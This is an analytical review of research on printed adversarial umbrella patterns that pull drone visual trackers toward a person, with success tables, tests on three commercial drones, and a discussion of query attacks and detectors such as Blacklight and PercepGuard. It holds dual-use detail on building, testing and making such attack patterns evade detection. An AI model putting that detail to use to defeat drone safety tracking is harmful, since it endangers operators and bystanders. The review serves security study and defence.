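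Their main score is the success rate over test frames, averaged over area and confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. A frame counts as a success if the box lies inside the umbrella, covers no more of the umbrella's area than the area threshold allows, and has a confidence above the confidence threshold. A very confident tracker whose box always covered half the umbrella would pass five of the nine area thresholds and score 56%. The score is therefore not the probability that a drone will come closer.

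Xie and colleagues write that halving the box's area would halve the drone's distance, but the proof of their distance formula uses lengths, not areas. Halving the area reduces each side to about 71% of its original length, so the drone would stop at about 71% of its original distance if the umbrella were as tall as the person.

The table compares both kinds of pattern with a simple alternative, an umbrella with a photograph of a person on it. Xie and colleagues applied all three to the video digitally. The last column gives the average score on the trackers that the pattern was not fitted to, which for the photograph means all four.

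| Umbrella | MixFormer | SiamRPN, AlexNet | SiamRPN, ResNet | SiamRPN, MobileNet | Average | Average on other trackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 46.3% | 37.2% | 24.9% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Basic pattern | 42.0% | 17.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 33.9% | 13.1% |
| Progressive pattern | 78.7% | 35.6% | 50.8% | 49.1% | 53.6% | 4.0% |

With full access to the tracker, the progressive pattern works best on average, but the photograph beats the basic pattern on three of the four trackers. It also beats the progressive pattern on SiamRPN with AlexNet, although Xie and colleagues say that their attack consistently beats the photograph. The photograph works much less well for anyone other than the person it shows. Its average fell to 27.3% when only the place was new, 15.0% when only the person was new and 12.6% when both were. The progressive pattern still averaged 34.0% when both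 were new.

Xie and colleagues then tested printed umbrellas with a drone they had built. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. The tests began at seven distances between 6 and 12 m, with the same person and place as in the training videos. Every umbrella brought the drone within 9 m every time, and all but one brought it within 6 m every time.

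Some of the starting distances already met the goals, which makes these results less impressive than they seem. If the starts were one metre apart, four of the seven were within 9 m before the attack began. The 0.5 m goal is a better test. Both progressive patterns tested met it from every starting distance, while the four basic patterns never did. Nobody flew the drone, so the test leaves out wind, braking and any loss of tracking caused by the drone's own movement.

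### Why steadier patterns transfer worse

The basic pattern fitted to MixFormer looks like a small standing person. The tracker locks on to this figure, which takes up the same share of the umbrella at any distance, so the drone stops once the figure looks as large as the real person did at the start. The progressive pattern contains finer detail that the camera can resolve only from nearby. As the drone approaches, the tracker locks on to smaller and smaller parts of the umbrella, so the drone keeps moving closer.

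The steadier pull makes the pattern transfer less well. The basic patterns average 13.1% on other trackers, 39% of their white-box average, while the progressive ones average 4.0%, or 7% of theirs. Xie and colleagues suggest that a human shape attracts many trackers, whereas the fine structure suits one network. This is plausible and agrees with the fake-target result, in which a patch partly steered trackers with other backbones. In both attacks, the object that the tracker should follow is already in the scene.

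The basic pattern fitted to MixFormer transfers best, averaging 18.2% on the other trackers, which are the three versions of SiamRPN. The pattern therefore transfers from a transformer tracker to Siamese ones. Its average is more than half the 31.1% achieved by patterns fitted to the SiamRPN trackers themselves.

But the photograph averages 32.5% on the same three trackers, even though nobody fitted its content to any tracker. Xie and colleagues chose its size to suit the four trackers on the test videos, which gave it some advantage. Even so, the 18.2% isn't good evidence that a hidden weakness of MixFormer carried over to SiamRPN, because the trackers may just be responding to a picture that looks like a person.

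### Thirty flights with three products

Xie and colleagues tested their umbrellas on the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, whose tracking software they couldn't inspect. Only the umbrella with the basic MixFormer pattern worked, and it worked on all three. The table shows how often each drone came within the three distances in ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
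|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller screen shows the box locking on to a small part of the umbrella as the drone descends towards the person. In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught this drone with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. They informed both manufacturers before publishing.

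Ten flights per drone show that the effect exists, but are too few to measure how often it occurs. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The rates also leave out the umbrellas that failed. An attacker who didn't know which pattern would work might fail several times, or would have to buy a drone and test the umbrellas on it first.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks the tracker's state before acting and that the two lighter drones don't, which would explain why only the lighter drones came within 0.5 m of the person. A simpler possible explanation is that the drones started at different distances. To get that close, the lighter drones had to cover three quarters of their starting distance to the person, while the Mini 4 Pro would have had to cover 96%. A pattern that reduces the distance by a fixed proportion could therefore bring the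 lighter drones within 0.5 m but not the Mini 4 Pro.

The only umbrella that worked in the flights also had the best transfer score, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that the software tests and the flights agree. With only a few umbrellas, though, the match could be luck. Xie and colleagues also suggest that patterns made on transformer trackers transfer better than those made on convolutional ones like SiamRPN, but the test can't separate the effect of the tracker type from that of the pattern's human shape.

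As a control, they repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. The effect therefore doesn't come just from hiding the person's body. Another umbrella with a similar range of brightness also failed, so brightness is an unlikely explanation.

However, they didn't fly the drones against the photograph. Since the working pattern resembles a person, an umbrella printed with an ordinary photograph of a person might have pulled the drones in just as well. If so, the drones would still be vulnerable, but an attacker would need neither a surrogate tracker nor gradients. That test would be easy to run, and without it we can't tell how much fitting the pattern to MixFormer contributed.

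### Whether owning the drone makes up for weak transfer

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns transfer poorly but argue that this should not be a major concern. An attacker could buy the same drone and reverse-engineer its tracking model. The attacker could also replace the gradients with a black-box search such as the IoU attack or DIMBA.

An attacker who extracted the model's weights by reverse engineering could carry out a white-box attack and would not need transfer. Xie and colleagues cite tools that recover neural networks from compiled programs, so extraction is plausible. But they don't report extracting a model from any of the three drones they had.

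A manufacturer can also protect the weights. Suya and colleagues consider the clearest case of unlimited queries to be a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, a protected part of the processor. The attacker can run the model as often as they like but can't read its parameters. Even an attacker who extracted the weights wouldn't learn from them how the flight controller responds to the tracker's bounding box.

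Black-box search is harder than Xie and colleagues suggest in their reply. The IoU attack makes new noise for every frame, so an attacker can't print it on an umbrella, and DIMBA fits its noise to the first frame of one video. A printed pattern has to work at many distances and angles, so the attacker would have to test each candidate from several positions.

Flight time is another obstacle. DIMBA needed 43,295 queries per video on OTB100. If each query were a one-minute flight, the search would take 30 days of flying, not counting time to charge. Feeding recorded video directly into the tracker would be faster, but Xie and colleagues don't show that any of the three drones allows this.

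A combination of transfer and queries seems more realistic. The attacker could compute a few patterns on different surrogates and test them on a purchased drone to find one that works. Xie and colleagues did something close to this when they tried several umbrellas on the same drones. Further flights might improve the best pattern, and a good starting point can greatly reduce the number of queries, as it did for the Square Attack, from 2,317 to 117. But each flight gives only a rough distance that changes with the wind and how the person holds the umbrella, instead of the exact confidence scores a classifier returns.

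### Detecting repeated queries

Companies that offer image classifiers online can check the images they receive for query attacks. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that relies on the fact that a query attack submits many nearly identical images. It hashes short runs of pixels in each image and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. If more than 25 match the fingerprint of an earlier image, it flags the new one. Because the hashing is one-way and includes a secret value, an attacker can't easily work out which pixels to change to avoid a match.

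Li and colleagues tested it against five query attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, usually within the first seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took up to 48 queries on average to detect. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

This protection assumes that the company hosts the model and sees every query. Someone who tests patterns on their own drone sends the manufacturer nothing, unless the drone uploads its video. The manufacturer could build the detector into the drone, but the owner might be able to clear its memory or switch to a second drone.

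Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who stops after each refusal and waits for the company to clear its database of fingerprints. The fastest attack needed 1,092 resets, which would take about three years at one reset a day, though an owner who could trigger the resets wouldn't have to wait.

Blacklight would also be a poor fit for an online tracker. It works only if ordinary queries rarely resemble each other, but neighbouring frames of an ordinary video are nearly identical. The detector would probably flag a normal video from a steady camera within a few frames.

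An online tracking service could compare whole videos instead. DIMBA submits the same video tens of thousands of times, changing the first frame slightly each time, and the IoU attack would send similar repeats if the attacker had to replay the video for every query. An honest customer might upload the same clip a few times, so the difference should be easy to detect, but Li and colleagues tested only image classification.

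Blacklight did worse in later tests, even for classifiers. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports that OARS, a method that uses the detector's refusals to learn how different the next query has to be, still succeeds 77.63% of the time. When the attacker didn't use OARS, Blacklight flagged only 3% of the Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet, compared with 94.9% in the original paper. Part of the gap may be because the attacker in the original test aimed for a particular wrong label, while any wrong label would do in the retest.

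The paper's own detector links similar queries into a graph and searches it for the pattern that an attack leaves over many queries. It reduces OARS's success rate to 4.08%, but it also relies on the model running as an online service. Neither detector can catch transferred noise or a printed object that the attacker developed elsewhere, because the victim receives no earlier queries.

A check that runs on the drone during flight doesn't require observing the attacker's preparations. Xie and colleagues tested their white-box attack against PercepGuard, which uses the last ten bounding boxes to test whether the tracked object still behaves like a pedestrian. PercepGuard's alarm rate was 0.7% on clean video and 60.7% under attack, but it fell to 2.8% when they trained the attack pattern to keep the box's shape human-like.

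VOGUES, which compares the tracker's box with the output of a person detector and a pose estimator, raised an alarm in 88.8% of cases under attack. It also raised one in 66.3% of cases with an ordinary umbrella, so a drone that relied on it would often stop following people carrying umbrellas. The pattern that worked on the commercial drones wasn't trained to evade such checks, so PercepGuard might have caught it, but Xie and colleagues didn't test this.
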